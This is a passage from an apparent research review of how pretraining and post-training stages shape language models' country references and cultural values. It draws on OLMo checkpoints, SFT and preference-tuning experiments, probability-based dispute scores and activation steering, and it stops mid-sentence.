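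*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in a larger study with different questions. Ten Chinese and ten American chat models answered a questionnaire about moral concerns and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or the death penalty can be justified. All 20 models answered more like American participants than Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity score, which ranges from −1 to 1, was 0.30 lower for Chinese participants than for Americans. Having a Chinese developer reduced this gap by only 0.03.

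The Chinese models in that study included larger versions of Qwen 2.5, Yi and Baichuan 2. So a model family can side with China in disputes and still answer questions about values as Americans do. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the American-like answers may come from the large amount of English web text, training on answers from OpenAI's models, or fine-tuning that stresses avoiding harm. They had no base models with which to test these explanations.

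Their results conflict with those of Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. Using statements from an online debating site, Negru and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 72B, which Haslett and colleagues also tested, matched Chinese values on all six of Hofstede's dimensions. DeepSeek-R1 was closer to the American models on several of them, including acceptance of hierarchy. One weakness is that the four models being tested also helped decide which value each statement measured. The comparison between Chinese and American models as groups also exaggerates their differences, because it used only statements on which the groups disagreed. Negru and colleagues think post-training is the more plausible source of these values, but they didn't test this.

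A model's opinions can be closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's without being very close to Americans'. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models with a benchmark, the average of human opinion across countries. DeepSeek-V3 did not match any country's opinions better than that average did.

DeepSeek can still take a Chinese point of view when a question concerns China's interests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model's answers in Chinese took a China-oriented perspective on questions such as "Which country will win the AI race?" The evidence is a few handwritten examples rather than a systematic test, but it fits the difference between questions that call for judging a dispute and questions about personal values.

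Most of these surveys tested only chat models, so they give little evidence of when in training the values arose. But *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) used 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys to compare models before and after preference tuning. Every model's answers were closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion before tuning, and the reverse was true afterwards. Agreement with the United States also rose relative to Jordan and China, but not relative to Brazil, Germany or Australia. A base model that spreads its probability evenly over the options will resemble countries where opinion is divided, so the early agreement with Nigeria may not be a real preference. The later move towards American opinion is harder to dismiss, although it could be part of a broader move towards opinions that several of these countries share.

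### Which changes carry over between tasks?

Base and chat models differ on all four kinds of task: open questions about culture, local facts, disputes and opinion surveys. This counts against the idea that chat models simply inherit their bias from pretraining. But a change in how models answer, such as giving longer lists, could produce some of these differences without any new preference.

The increase for the United States appears in local facts and opinion surveys, but not in the average results for CROQ. The difference may be due to language rather than the type of question, since the CROQ comparison of base and chat models used only English, while the US bias score excludes English. Repeating the CROQ comparison in Spanish or Korean would help show whether language is the cause.

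Qwen's shift towards China is the clearest change that two tasks share. After post-training, Qwen2.5-7B mentions China far more often in CROQ and shifts strongly towards China in disputes between countries. A single cause in Alibaba's post-training could explain both changes. But Alibaba's models don't favour China on every task. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, the newer Qwen3-VL-32B chose the United States 94% of the time when it had to guess a user's country without any clues.

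The increase in mentions of Japan has appeared only in open questions about culture. Qwen2.5-7B mentions Japan more often in CROQ after post-training, but in disputes between China and Japan, the chat model's answers favour China by odds of about 80 to 1. A model can evidently choose Japan as an example of a culture without taking Japan's side. Any training data or rater preferences behind Japan's prominence therefore probably concern what makes a good cultural example rather than favouring Japan in general. Experiments on the source of that prominence need to count references to Japan directly, because scores for local facts, disputes or values can move in a different direction.

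## Which stage of post-training changes the references?

Researchers have tested the country references of four OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) after separate stages of training. In all four, the largest change came with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In three of them, SFT raised the share of answers that mention Japan from about 5% to between 28% and 37%. In the fourth, it raised the United States' share from 8% to 49%. The later stages made smaller changes, though some were still large, and not all were in the same direction. It is less clear why SFT has this effect, because India, not Japan, ranks first in the published counts of countries in training data.

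### Testing a model after each stage

Comparing a base model with its chat version gives only the combined effect of SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose Japan appears in 5% of the base model's answers and 17% of the chat model's. SFT may have added 12 percentage points and the later stages nothing, or SFT may have added 23 and the later stages removed 11. Comparing *staged checkpoints*, copies of one model saved after each stage, shows which happened. Someone trying to reduce the preference would look for its source in the SFT data in either case, but in the second they would also want to know what the later stages did to lower it.

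They also avoid part of the prompt-format problem. An SFT checkpoint and a final chat model can both answer a plain question, unlike a base model, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either one with the base model.

Comparing checkpoints from different stages can't show whether a change within a stage came from particular examples or from the model simply learning to answer questions. The stages also overlap. Ai2 put some of its instruction data into OLMo 2's mid-training, so the base models had already been trained on examples like those used in SFT.

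### Country references in four OLMo models

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave the 1,320 English CROQ questions to the base, SFT and final versions of four models, including Olmo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. OLMo-2-7B mentioned the United States 97 times as a base model, 520 times after SFT and 566 times in its final version. Its normalised entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after SFT and was 0.64 in the final version. Olmo-3-7B's mentions of Japan rose from 35 in the base version to 395 after SFT and 478 in the final version.

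These counts exaggerate some of the changes, because Olmo-3-7B's base version left 608 questions unanswered and its SFT version only 85. The table therefore gives each country's mentions as a percentage of answered questions. The last column is the effective number of places. Each cell lists the values for the base, SFT and final versions, in that order.

| Model | Unanswered questions | Japan, % | United States, % | Effective number of places |
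|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 109 → 252 → 53 | 5 → 12 → 13 | 8 → 49 → 45 | 49 → 24 → 26 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 155 → 33 → 44 | 5 → 28 → 17 | 19 → 30 → 29 | 31 → 26 → 37 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 608 → 85 → 41 | 5 → 32 → 37 | 26 → 17 → 13 | 33 → 27 → 22 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 608 → 88 → 200 | 5 → 37 → 34 | 26 → 17 → 26 | 33 → 24 → 27 |

The base version's unanswered questions are unlikely to explain why Olmo-3-7B mentions Japan more often after SFT. The base version would match the SFT version's 395 mentions only if Japan were its answer to 59% of the questions it left unanswered, compared with 5% of those it answered.

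The Olmo 3 base model also differs from other developers' base models. It mentioned the United States 5.3 times as often as Japan, close to the ratio of at least 5.4 in English web text. The eight base models from Meta, Google, Mistral AI and Alibaba mentioned the United States only about twice as often as Japan on average. Olmo 3 therefore shows no sign that Japan was unusually prominent before post-training, but this evidence is not very strong because the base model left almost half the questions unanswered.

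Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the SFT data and that later training largely preserves it. The table also shows the bias appearing mainly at SFT, but the later changes are not always small. In OLMo-2-32B, training after SFT cut Japan's share from 28% to 17%, removing nearly half of what SFT had added. They also report that later training does not restore the balance of the base models, but the final OLMo-2-32B spreads its references more widely than its base version, as measured by effective number of places. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, later training raised the United States' share from 17% to 26% and India's from 9% to 16%. Each of these versions gave more than 1,000 answers, so shifts this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

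SFT may have the largest effect partly because it uses the most examples. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 was trained on 939,000 examples in SFT, 378,000 in preference tuning and 29,900 in reinforcement learning.

The final versions combine the effects of preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Ai2 has published a separate checkpoint of OLMo-2-32B taken after preference tuning, but the CROQ comparison didn't include it. The model's reinforcement learning used mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check, which seldom involve choosing a country. Preference tuning is therefore more likely to have caused the fall in Japan's share from 28% to 17%. Asking that checkpoint the same 1,320 questions would be an easy way to check.

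### The missing stage in Olmo 3

The table leaves out a step in the sequence for Olmo-3-7B. Ettinger and colleagues explain that they started the SFT of the ordinary chat model from the SFT version of the Think model rather than from the base model, because this "warm start" gave better results. In order of training, Japan's share was therefore 5% in the base model, 37% after the Think SFT, 32% after the ordinary SFT and 37% in the final chat model.

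Japan's share had thus already risen before the model saw the ordinary SFT data, and it fell slightly during that stage. The clearest change during ordinary SFT was in mentions of France, which rose from 1% of answers to 9%. The Think data, which train the model to reason at length, are therefore the first place to look for the source of Olmo 3's preference for Japan. The ordinary SFT data may still have helped maintain the preference.

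### Nearly the same SFT data, different favourites

After SFT, OLMo-2-7B mentioned the United States four times as often as Japan, while OLMo-2-32B mentioned the two countries about equally often (390 and 361 times). The two models had nearly the same SFT data, so the data probably doesn't explain the difference.

Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) describes two changes to the SFT data for the larger model. Ai2 removed examples that mentioned a date cutoff left over from the language models that generated them. It also kept synthetic mathematics problems only if a majority of five generated answers agreed. Neither change should much affect which countries a model names. The two models were also pretrained on the same text, which the smaller model went through once and the larger one about one and a half times.

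The SFT data alone don't determine which country a model comes to favour. If they did, these two models should have ended up with similar favourites. How often the base models mentioned a country overall doesn't predict the result either. The 32-billion-parameter base model mentioned the United States in 19% of its answers and the smaller one in 8%, yet after post-training the smaller model favoured the United States much more strongly.

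The remaining possible explanations are the size of the model, the amount of pretraining, the fine-tuning settings (the learning rate was about five times as high for the smaller model) and an interaction between the data and the model. For example, a larger model might learn a preference that appears in only some of the SFT answers, while a smaller one learns a cruder tendency to name the United States. But larger models don't mention Japan more often in general, since the smaller and larger chat models in both Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 do so about equally often.

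Chance could also play a part, since each model comes from a single training run. Repeating the SFT of OLMo-2-7B with the examples in a different order would show how much the country it refers to most often varies between runs. Testing Ai2's 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model would help show whether the references change gradually with model size.

### What different SFT data do to the same model

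Researchers can test whether the content of SFT examples matters by training copies of one base model on different SFT data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this for opinions on contested subjects. They used two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and trained one copy of each on WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations, and another on Alpaca. Alpaca consists of about 52,000 instructions and answers that an earlier OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples.

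At regular points during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They collected five answers to each question and used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%. The paper's main measure, *drift magnitude*, is the change in the average probability of a stance from the start of a training stage to its end.

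On immigration, fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but increased support for immigration by 0.15. These changes match the datasets. Among sampled examples related to the test questions, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Since the base model and the questions were the same, the difference must come from the SFT data.

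The change was also fast. The probability of a neutral answer was close to its peak after 9% of the training on WildChat, or roughly 69,000 examples. SFT can therefore have a large effect with far fewer examples than a typical SFT dataset contains.

Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality about immigration comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote WildChat's answers and tended to avoid taking sides. If they are right, training a model on this data to follow instructions also unintentionally gave it GPT-3.5's tendency. A tendency to choose Japan as an example could pass between models in the same way.

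This evidence is about opinions rather than countries, and it comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. The paper does cite a 2026 post in which Engels and colleagues found that SFT was the main source of safety behaviour in Google's much larger Gemini models. For countries, the two OLMo 2 models are a reason for caution, because they had different preferences after SFT on nearly identical data.

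### When preference tuning changes a model

Bhatia and colleagues then applied three methods of preference tuning to their SFT models: PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO trains a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer, then trains the language model to score well with it. SimPO is similar to DPO, but its formula doesn't include the starting model. The preferences came from HH-RLHF, where people compared answers, and UltraFeedback, where a language model rated them.

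The paper describes the resulting changes as minimal or absent, which is too strong for its own figures. With UltraFeedback, the probability of a neutral answer fell for all three methods on all three topics reported in detail:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

SimPO also raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27, compared with 0.38 for SFT on WildChat and 0.15 for SFT on Alpaca. Preference tuning usually, but not always, changed the models' stances less than SFT did.

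*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* found that preference tuning moved models away from Nigerian opinion. A consistent fall in neutral answers may also help to explain this shift, since a model that more often commits to one answer is a worse match for a country where opinion is divided.

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the changes were limited because the preferred and rejected answers in both datasets usually take a similar stance. Most pairs differ in length, tone or style, so they can't teach a model much about immigration.

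For this test, Qwen2.5-72B wrote one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. With the supportive answers labelled as preferred, DPO increased the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO increased it by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposing immigration, and PPO again had almost no effect. Weakening PPO's penalty for moving away from the SFT model allowed larger changes.

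Thaler and colleagues suggested that, for gender, the difference in mentions between preferred and rejected answers matters more than the total number of mentions. The same should be true for countries. OLMo-2-32B's references to Japan decline after SFT, which could be explained by its preference data if the rejected answers mention Japan more often than the preferred ones. Ai2 has published those data, so researchers could count the mentions in both sets of answers.

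The same count would help show whether raters favour Japan itself or only favour longer answers, which could mention Japan more often because they have room for more examples. When the two answers being compared are equally long and detailed, the preferred one should still mention Japan more often if raters favour Japan, but this difference should disappear if they only favour length.

### How much cultural content each stage contains

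The cultural content of training data falls sharply after pretraining, but not steadily. Sahu and colleagues classify 65% of CulturaX (a pretraining dataset) as cultural, compared with 12% of Dolci Instruct SFT (Olmo 3's ordinary SFT dataset), 18% of UltraFeedback, and 0.8% of OpenThoughts (a dataset for training models to reason). The paper's text describes UltraFeedback as less cultural than Dolci, which contradicts its overall percentages.

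The rise comes from the mix of subjects. Mathematics makes up 42% of the tagged Dolci prompts and 4% of those in UltraFeedback. Within the humanities and arts alone, the cultural share falls at each step, from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci, 36% in UltraFeedback and 26% in OpenThoughts.

Sahu and colleagues attribute the overall decline largely to the growing emphasis on mathematics, code and science. Based on their figures for each subject, this shift accounts for about a quarter of the drop from CulturaX to Dolci, or 14 of 53 percentage points. If Dolci had the same mix of subjects as CulturaX but kept its own cultural share within each subject, its overall share would be 26% instead of 12%. With the same adjustment, UltraFeedback's share would be 23%, slightly below Dolci's adjusted share.

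The other three quarters of the drop occur within subjects. Some of this may come from the method, because the tagging model read whole web pages but only the prompts in the post-training data. A page of several thousand words is far more likely to mention a festival or a currency than a one-line question.

Some post-training datasets contain more cultural content. In the Aya Dataset, written by an international community of contributors, 68% of prompts are cultural. In PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings from people in many countries, the share is 50%.

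A lack of cultural examples also doesn't explain why a model would choose Japan in particular, because it gives the model less practice with every country. The model would come to prefer Japan only if the remaining examples favoured it or if the model forgot other countries faster.

### Two attempts to restore cultural content

Sahu and colleagues also ran two fine-tuning trials on Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They translated part of Dolci into 66 other languages, which gave them 3.1 million examples, and tagged about 475,000 of these as cultural.

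In one trial, a version of Tiny Aya that had already been post-trained received further training on the cultural examples alone. Its accuracy on NormAd, which tests whether a model can judge if behaviour is acceptable in a given country, rose only from 70.8% to 71.0%. Its accuracy fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge about different countries, and by 5.0 points on mathematics.

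In the other trial, they trained the base model on all 3.1 million examples, with labels for features such as the subject, type of culture and location. They attached the labels to both prompts and answers but left many out at random, so the model would learn to work without them. Its accuracy on NormAd was 73.4%, compared with 65.4% for a model trained on the same examples without labels. It was also 6.0 points more accurate on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, but 1.0 point less accurate on BLEnD.

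Labelling the data seems more promising than selecting the cultural part of it, but each result comes from a single run. The trials also started from different models, and the post-trained one already did well on NormAd, so it had less room to improve. More importantly for country references, the questions in NormAd and BLEnD are about particular countries. They can show whether a model is more accurate about Ethiopia or handles its customs better, but not whether it would refer to Ethiopia when a question doesn't specify a country.

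### India leads the counts

India is the most common location among the cultural examples in both CulturaX and Dolci. Only India, China and the United States are in the top ten of both datasets, so Japan is in the top ten of at most one. Yet after training on Dolci, Olmo-3-7B mentioned Japan 395 times and India 97 times, so its references did not follow how often each country appears in these examples.

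India leads in CulturaX partly because the samples are the same size for every language except English, which gives more weight to countries with many languages. In the Dolci count, a prompt can count towards a country without teaching the model to choose that country. In one of the paper's examples, the tagging model labelled a request for a translation into Brazilian Portuguese as cultural and assigned it to Brazil. Across the pooled datasets, 95% of translation requests counted as cultural.

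The count also misses the examples that matter most for a model's default references. If someone asks how families celebrate the new year and the answer describes a temple in Kyoto, the example adds nothing to Japan's total because the prompt contains no location. Sahu and colleagues assume that a cultural prompt will receive a cultural answer. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't show which country the answer refers to.

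Dolci Instruct SFT is also the wrong dataset for explaining Olmo 3's preference, because Japan's share had already reached 37% before the model trained on it. These counts therefore don't explain Japan's prominence, though SFT data could still be its source.

### Answers written by other models

Language models now write many of the answers in SFT datasets, and those models may already favour Japan. Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1 when they prepared Dolci Instruct SFT. CROQ did not test GPT-4.1, but it tested GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model. Across 24 languages and excluding own-country references, GPT-4o-mini mentioned the United States 944 times, Japan 811 times and India 451 times. If GPT-4.1 mentions countries in similar proportions, a model trained on its answers to open questions could learn to favour the United States and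 Japan without any developer intending this. But that alone would not explain why the final version of Olmo-3-7B mentions Japan almost three times as often as the United States.

Training on other models' answers could help explain why models from different companies have similar favourites. Developers who train on answers from the same few chat models give their own models some of the same habits, even if the models' pretraining text differs. This would not explain why those chat models favoured Japan in the first place.

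OLMo 2 also fits poorly with the idea that such answers spread a preference for Japan. Its SFT data also include a good deal of model-generated material. Its post-training follows Ai2's earlier recipe, Tülu 3, for which language models generated 43% of the 939,344 prompts by writing from the point of view of invented people. Yet OLMo-2-7B came to favour the United States. Either the answers in this dataset don't favour Japan, or the smaller model failed to learn the preference that OLMo-2-32B partly acquired.

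Counting the countries mentioned in SFT answers to prompts that name none would help decide between these possibilities. OLMo's SFT data are public. For models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers don't publish theirs, *Extracting alignment data in open models* suggests a partial substitute. The paper prompts OLMo 2 with only the markers that open a user's turn, then compares the text it generates with its real SFT data. Prompting Qwen the same way might show whether questions about culture bring up answers set in Japan and China, although the model's own tendencies would also affect the text.

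## Does post-training create the preference or bring out one already there?

Post-training probably creates or strengthens the preference for Japan, rather than just bringing out one that the base model already had at full strength. Three base models in CROQ answered nearly every question but mentioned Japan less than half as often as their chat versions. It is harder to tell whether the preference was new or already present in a weaker form, partly because base and chat models usually take these tests under different conditions. Other experiments have gotten models to give local answers that they don't give by default. This shows that the models know those answers, but it doesn't explain where the defaults came from.

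### How CROQ prompted its base models

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave four example questions with answers to the base models only. Two tested general knowledge, such as the chemical symbol for water. The other two asked about religion "in region/place", and each answer began with a choice of country.

A base model may repeat a country from the examples. The researchers classed such answers as unanswered and left the example countries out of their counts. This stops the examples from inflating any country's total, but it makes the number of unanswered questions harder to interpret. For example, the high number for the base version of Llama-3.1-70B includes both answers that named no place and answers that copied an example. The method also excludes answers where the model would have chosen an example country anyway.

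Both country examples are about religion, which might also make the models more likely to name countries known for their religious traditions, even when the question is about trade. India appears in 14% of the base models' answers and 7% of the chat models'. The examples may account for part of that difference, though nobody has tested this.

To check the effect of the prompt, the researchers gave the base-model prompt to the final chat versions of OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3-7B. These models still favoured Japan and the United States, and OLMo-2-32B was the most stable. So the base-model prompt doesn't hide the preference in a model that shows it when asked a plain question.

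That leaves open whether the prompt can bring out a preference in a model that has had no post-training. A chat model has learned to answer questions and can still do so in an unfamiliar format, while a base model has only the four examples to guide it. Prompting the base models in several other ways would complete the control by showing whether mentions of Japan rise. The control also includes none of the four model families in the main comparison. And every model ran with its default sampling settings, so differences in temperature may have contributed.

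Even so, the CROQ prompt is a reasonable test for a latent preference, because base models that follow it reply in roughly the form an assistant would. Mistral-7B and the two Gemma models are the clearest cases, since their base versions left few questions unanswered. If these base models had lacked only the habit of answering, they should have mentioned Japan about as often as their chat versions did. Post-training could still have sharpened a weak preference that the base models already had.

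### Giving both versions the same examples

Mor-Lan and colleagues avoided most of these problems in LocQA, their test of local facts. They gave both versions the same three neutral examples, such as a question about the largest ocean. These examples contain no country that a model could copy or exclude and no cultural topic that could carry over into its next answer, so they show only that a short answer is enough.

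The format still differed slightly, because base models received the examples as one continuous text and chat models received them as earlier turns in a conversation. The same examples can also affect the two versions differently. Each example had one answer, yet the chat models listed more answers per question than the base models did. A base model has little besides the examples to indicate how long an answer should be, while a chat model also has a style it learned in post-training.

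Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, gave all their open-weight models, both base and chat, the same plain text without chat markers. This makes the input identical, but it tests the chat models in a format that ordinary users never see. Testing the chat models in both formats takes little extra work and shows how much the format matters.

### Reading a preference from probabilities

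Bladon and Bent had models answer A or B to questions about disputes between countries, and the score depends only on the ratio of the two letters' probabilities. If A has a probability of 0.75 and B has 0.25, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The score is the same if A has 0.0003 and B has 0.0001, although the model would then begin its answer with one of these letters only once in 2,500 attempts.

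Mistral's base model came close to the second case, giving the two letters a combined probability of 0.0004, while the other six base models gave them at least 0.99. Mistral's chat model gave them 0.09 in English and 0.60 in French, so its apparent switch from opposing France to supporting it coincided with a large change in how often it answered with one of the letters.

A low combined probability for the letters can also look like a refusal. GLM's chat model gave the letters almost no probability because it began with a line break. In all 15 answers that the researchers let it write out, a letter followed the line break. When they supplied the line break, the letters' combined probability rose to at least 0.91.

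For Yi, the scoring method changed the direction of the result. Yi's chat model often answers "(A)" with a bracket, so 40% of its first-token probability went to the opening bracket. On a scale where positive numbers favour China, the base model scored −0.47 and the chat model scored −0.22 before any correction for the bracket. Post-training therefore seemed to have moved Yi 0.25 towards its developer's country, as it had other Chinese models. When the opening bracket was supplied, the chat model scored −0.72, a move of 0.25 away from China.

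A high combined probability doesn't guarantee a valid test either. Bladon and Bent argue that Qwen's base model is close to neutral, because it gave the two letters a combined probability of 0.998 and the same test found a strong preference in the chat model. But a base model can pick up from the layout that a letter comes next without connecting the letters to the countries. The researchers average over both orders of the countries, so a model that chooses by position would score near zero, as a neutral one would. Questions with known answers in the same layout, such as which of two countries is larger, would distinguish a model that chooses by position from a neutral one.

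They did run a related check, which led them to drop another model, DeepSeek-LLM 7B. Its base version was scored on which country acted more justifiably and on which acted less justifiably. The two sets of scores should have moved in opposite directions, but they rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.91, so the base version was probably responding to the wording or the position.

Unlike the base prompts, the chat prompts also included a sentence telling the model that both sides had valid perspectives but it had to choose. Bladon and Bent tested the sentence's effect on Qwen and Mistral by removing it from the chat prompts and, separately, by adding it to the base prompts. In every arrangement, Qwen's shift towards China stayed between 3.20 and 3.35, and Mistral's shift away from China between 2.27 and 2.58. This control is better than CROQ's because it also changes the base model's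 prompt. Rewording the question changed the size of the chat models' preferences by up to about 30% but never their direction.

### Base models that have already seen instructions

Bladon and Bent measured how unevenly each model treated the eight countries. The spread was 19.9 percentage points for GLM's base model, compared with 2.4 to 8.9 for the other base models. Post-training narrowed GLM's spread to 3.8 but widened the spread in every other family. They suspect that GLM's base model had already been trained on instruction data. They therefore leave it out of their conclusion that base models are nearly neutral.

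The suspicion of earlier tuning is reasonable, but it is based on the same scores that the conclusion is about. If researchers exclude a base model because it has strong preferences, the remaining ones will look neutral whether or not pretraining creates preferences. They need separate evidence of earlier tuning. For example, they could use the prompting method from *Extracting alignment data in open models* to see whether the base model produces text like a chat dataset.

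Instruction data in late pretraining also makes the question less clear. Suppose a developer moves 100,000 question-and-answer examples from supervised fine-tuning to the end of pretraining. The final chat model may behave much as before, but the base model will share some of its preferences. Someone comparing the base and chat models would then attribute to pretraining an effect they would previously have attributed to post-training, although the examples are the same. Which stage changed the model is therefore a separate question from which text changed it, and someone who wants to remove a preference mainly needs to know which text.

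This overlap makes base models look more like chat models, so comparing the two usually understates the effect of instruction data. It could also explain why the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen mentioned Japan more often, relative to the United States, than expected from English web text. Their late pretraining data may have included answers from chatbots that already favoured Japan.

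Olmo 3's base model rarely mentioned Japan, even though its mid-training included instruction data. If practice in answering questions were enough to bring out a preference for Japan at full strength, the base model should already have shown some sign of it. This evidence is limited because the model left many questions unanswered.

### When the country is stated and when it is implied

A model can contain local knowledge that its default answers don't show. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

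The dataset built to measure this difference has nearly 12,000 questions in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. The questions are about names, cities and customs, and each has one American answer and one from another country. In the stated version, an English question begins with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". In the implied version, the question is in Turkish, and the language is the only clue to the country. The gap is the difference between the two versions in the share of local answers.

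The average gap was 35 percentage points for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the 27B version. It was 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B. Putting a single word such as "baklava" or "lira" before the question greatly reduced the gap in every model, so the models needed very little context to give local answers.

Some of the gap has causes other than a preference for American answers. The questions about cities ask the model to guess where the user lives, and GPT-4o sensibly declined to answer 64% of them when the prompt stated no country. The two versions also differ in language, so weaker skill in Turkish or Bengali could widen the gap.

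*The Masked Advantage* shows how much language skill can matter. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 languages with English, using questions about local culture and general questions that need no local knowledge. On the general questions, every model in their main results did better in English. To remove this effect of language skill, they calculated

knowledge gap = (local language − English, on cultural questions) − (local language − English, on general questions)

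with each term on a log-odds scale. For Telugu and Nepali, the average differences were −0.27 on cultural questions and −1.22 on general ones, which gives a knowledge gap of −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. The models did slightly worse on cultural questions in these languages than in English. But their odds of a correct answer were about 2.6 times what their general skill in the languages would predict. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

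These prompts named the country, so the result reflects what the models know, not which places they refer to by default. The method would also work for comparing base and chat models, because control questions can show how much of a change comes from general skill at the test.

Stating the country doesn't always override the American default. In another part of LocQA, Mor-Lan and colleagues put a label such as "Locale: Mexico" before the question and examined the wrong answers. In more accurate models, a larger share of the errors contained the US answer (r = 0.49, or 0.64 among models with over 70% accuracy). They conclude that greater capability removes random mistakes but leaves the American default in place.

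A stronger model can have a larger share of American errors while making fewer of them. For example, if a weak model makes 400 errors and 80 are American, the share is 20%, while a strong model with 40 American errors out of 100 has a share of 40%. The model that judged the answers also counted any mention of the US answer, even one made only for comparison. Still, the test shows that an American default can persist when the question is no longer ambiguous.

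### Steering a model towards local answers

Veselovsky and colleagues also recovered local answers without stating the country. A language model processes text in successive layers, each of which passes on a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts that began with "I live in Turkey", did the same for prompts without that sentence, and took the difference:

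v = average activation with the country stated − average activation without it

Adding a multiple of v to the activations at one layer makes the model more likely to give Turkish answers, even if the prompt never mentions Turkey. This technique is called *steering*.

Every question in the first tests had two options, one of them American, so a vector that meant only "not American" could have produced the improvement. A repeat of the test therefore used five options, one from each country. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the table gives the percentage of answers that matched the country associated with the prompt's language. Guessing would give 20%.

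| Country | Country implied | Steered with the average of the other countries' vectors | Steered with the country's own vector | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8 | 53.7 | 71.9 | 86.3 |
| France | 23.3 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 86.0 |
| Russia | 28.6 | 56.5 | 54.2 | 91.4 |
| Turkey | 28.5 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 84.1 |
| United States | 21.9 | 37.1 | 59.6 | 84.8 |

Steering helped for every country, but only slightly for France and never as much as stating the country. The averaged vector evidently encodes more than "not American", because adding it raised the share of American answers to English prompts from 21.9% to 37.1%. The gains may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers report results at the best layer and strength for each country.

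Without steering, Gemma chose the American option about as often as it would have by guessing when the prompt was in English and stated no country. Its low scores in French and Turkish may therefore come mostly from failing to use the prompt's language as a clue to the country, rather than from defaulting to American answers.

Steering can also be imprecise. When asked for a traditional dance, a model steered with the Turkish vector described the dabke, which it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. With the Bangladeshi vector, it described a dance from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu.

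### Why recovered answers don't show where a default came from

If a chat model gives the right local answer after prompting or steering, it has kept that knowledge through post-training, but we learn little from this about whether pretraining or post-training caused its default answers. Two chat models could both give American answers to questions in Turkish, one because it learned to from web text and the other because fine-tuning replaced the Turkish answers it used to give. Both would still know the facts about Turkey, so stating the country in the prompt could recover Turkish answers from either one.

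Steering has the same limitation. Researchers can steer one model towards several countries, so steering a base model towards Japan wouldn't show that it had a hidden preference for Japan. To learn when a default arose, they would need to measure the gap between stated and implied countries in the base model and again after each training stage. Veselovsky and colleagues tested both the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but they don't compare the two in their discussion.

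*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) compared a 12-billion-parameter Gemma base model with versions trained from it using three methods meant to help a model apply what it knows in one language to others. For all three methods, the researchers used 6,000 English instructions with answers, which they machine-translated into six languages. They scored every version the same way, by finding which answer option had the highest probability.

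All three methods improved average accuracy on general questions but reduced it on BLEnD's questions about everyday life. The researchers had removed the country from the BLEnD questions, so only the language implied it. The largest average loss on these questions was 3.4 percentage points, from a DPO-based method that raised accuracy on general questions by 1.9 points. Post-training can therefore make a model less likely to give local answers, even when it is meant to improve performance in the question's language.

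A fourth method involved no training. Han and colleagues steered the base model's activations towards those for English prompts, which also reduced its accuracy on the local questions. A default can therefore change without new examples that favour another country. A shift in how the model represents other languages may be enough. Further steering, at different layers for general and local knowledge, recovered only some of the losses.

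These experiments show that training can make a model less likely to give local answers even when it keeps much of the knowledge behind them. They are less useful for explaining the preference for Japan, because it isn't obvious why a model that stops using the prompt's language as a clue would choose Japan instead.

### How much of a survey result comes from the survey?

Studies of values have a measurement problem of their own, which Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, examined in 12 models. They asked each model ten questions from international values surveys and used the answers to place it on a map with 88 countries. They varied the instructions in 30 ways, and repeated the questions with the wording fixed to measure random variation. For each model and question, they then calculated

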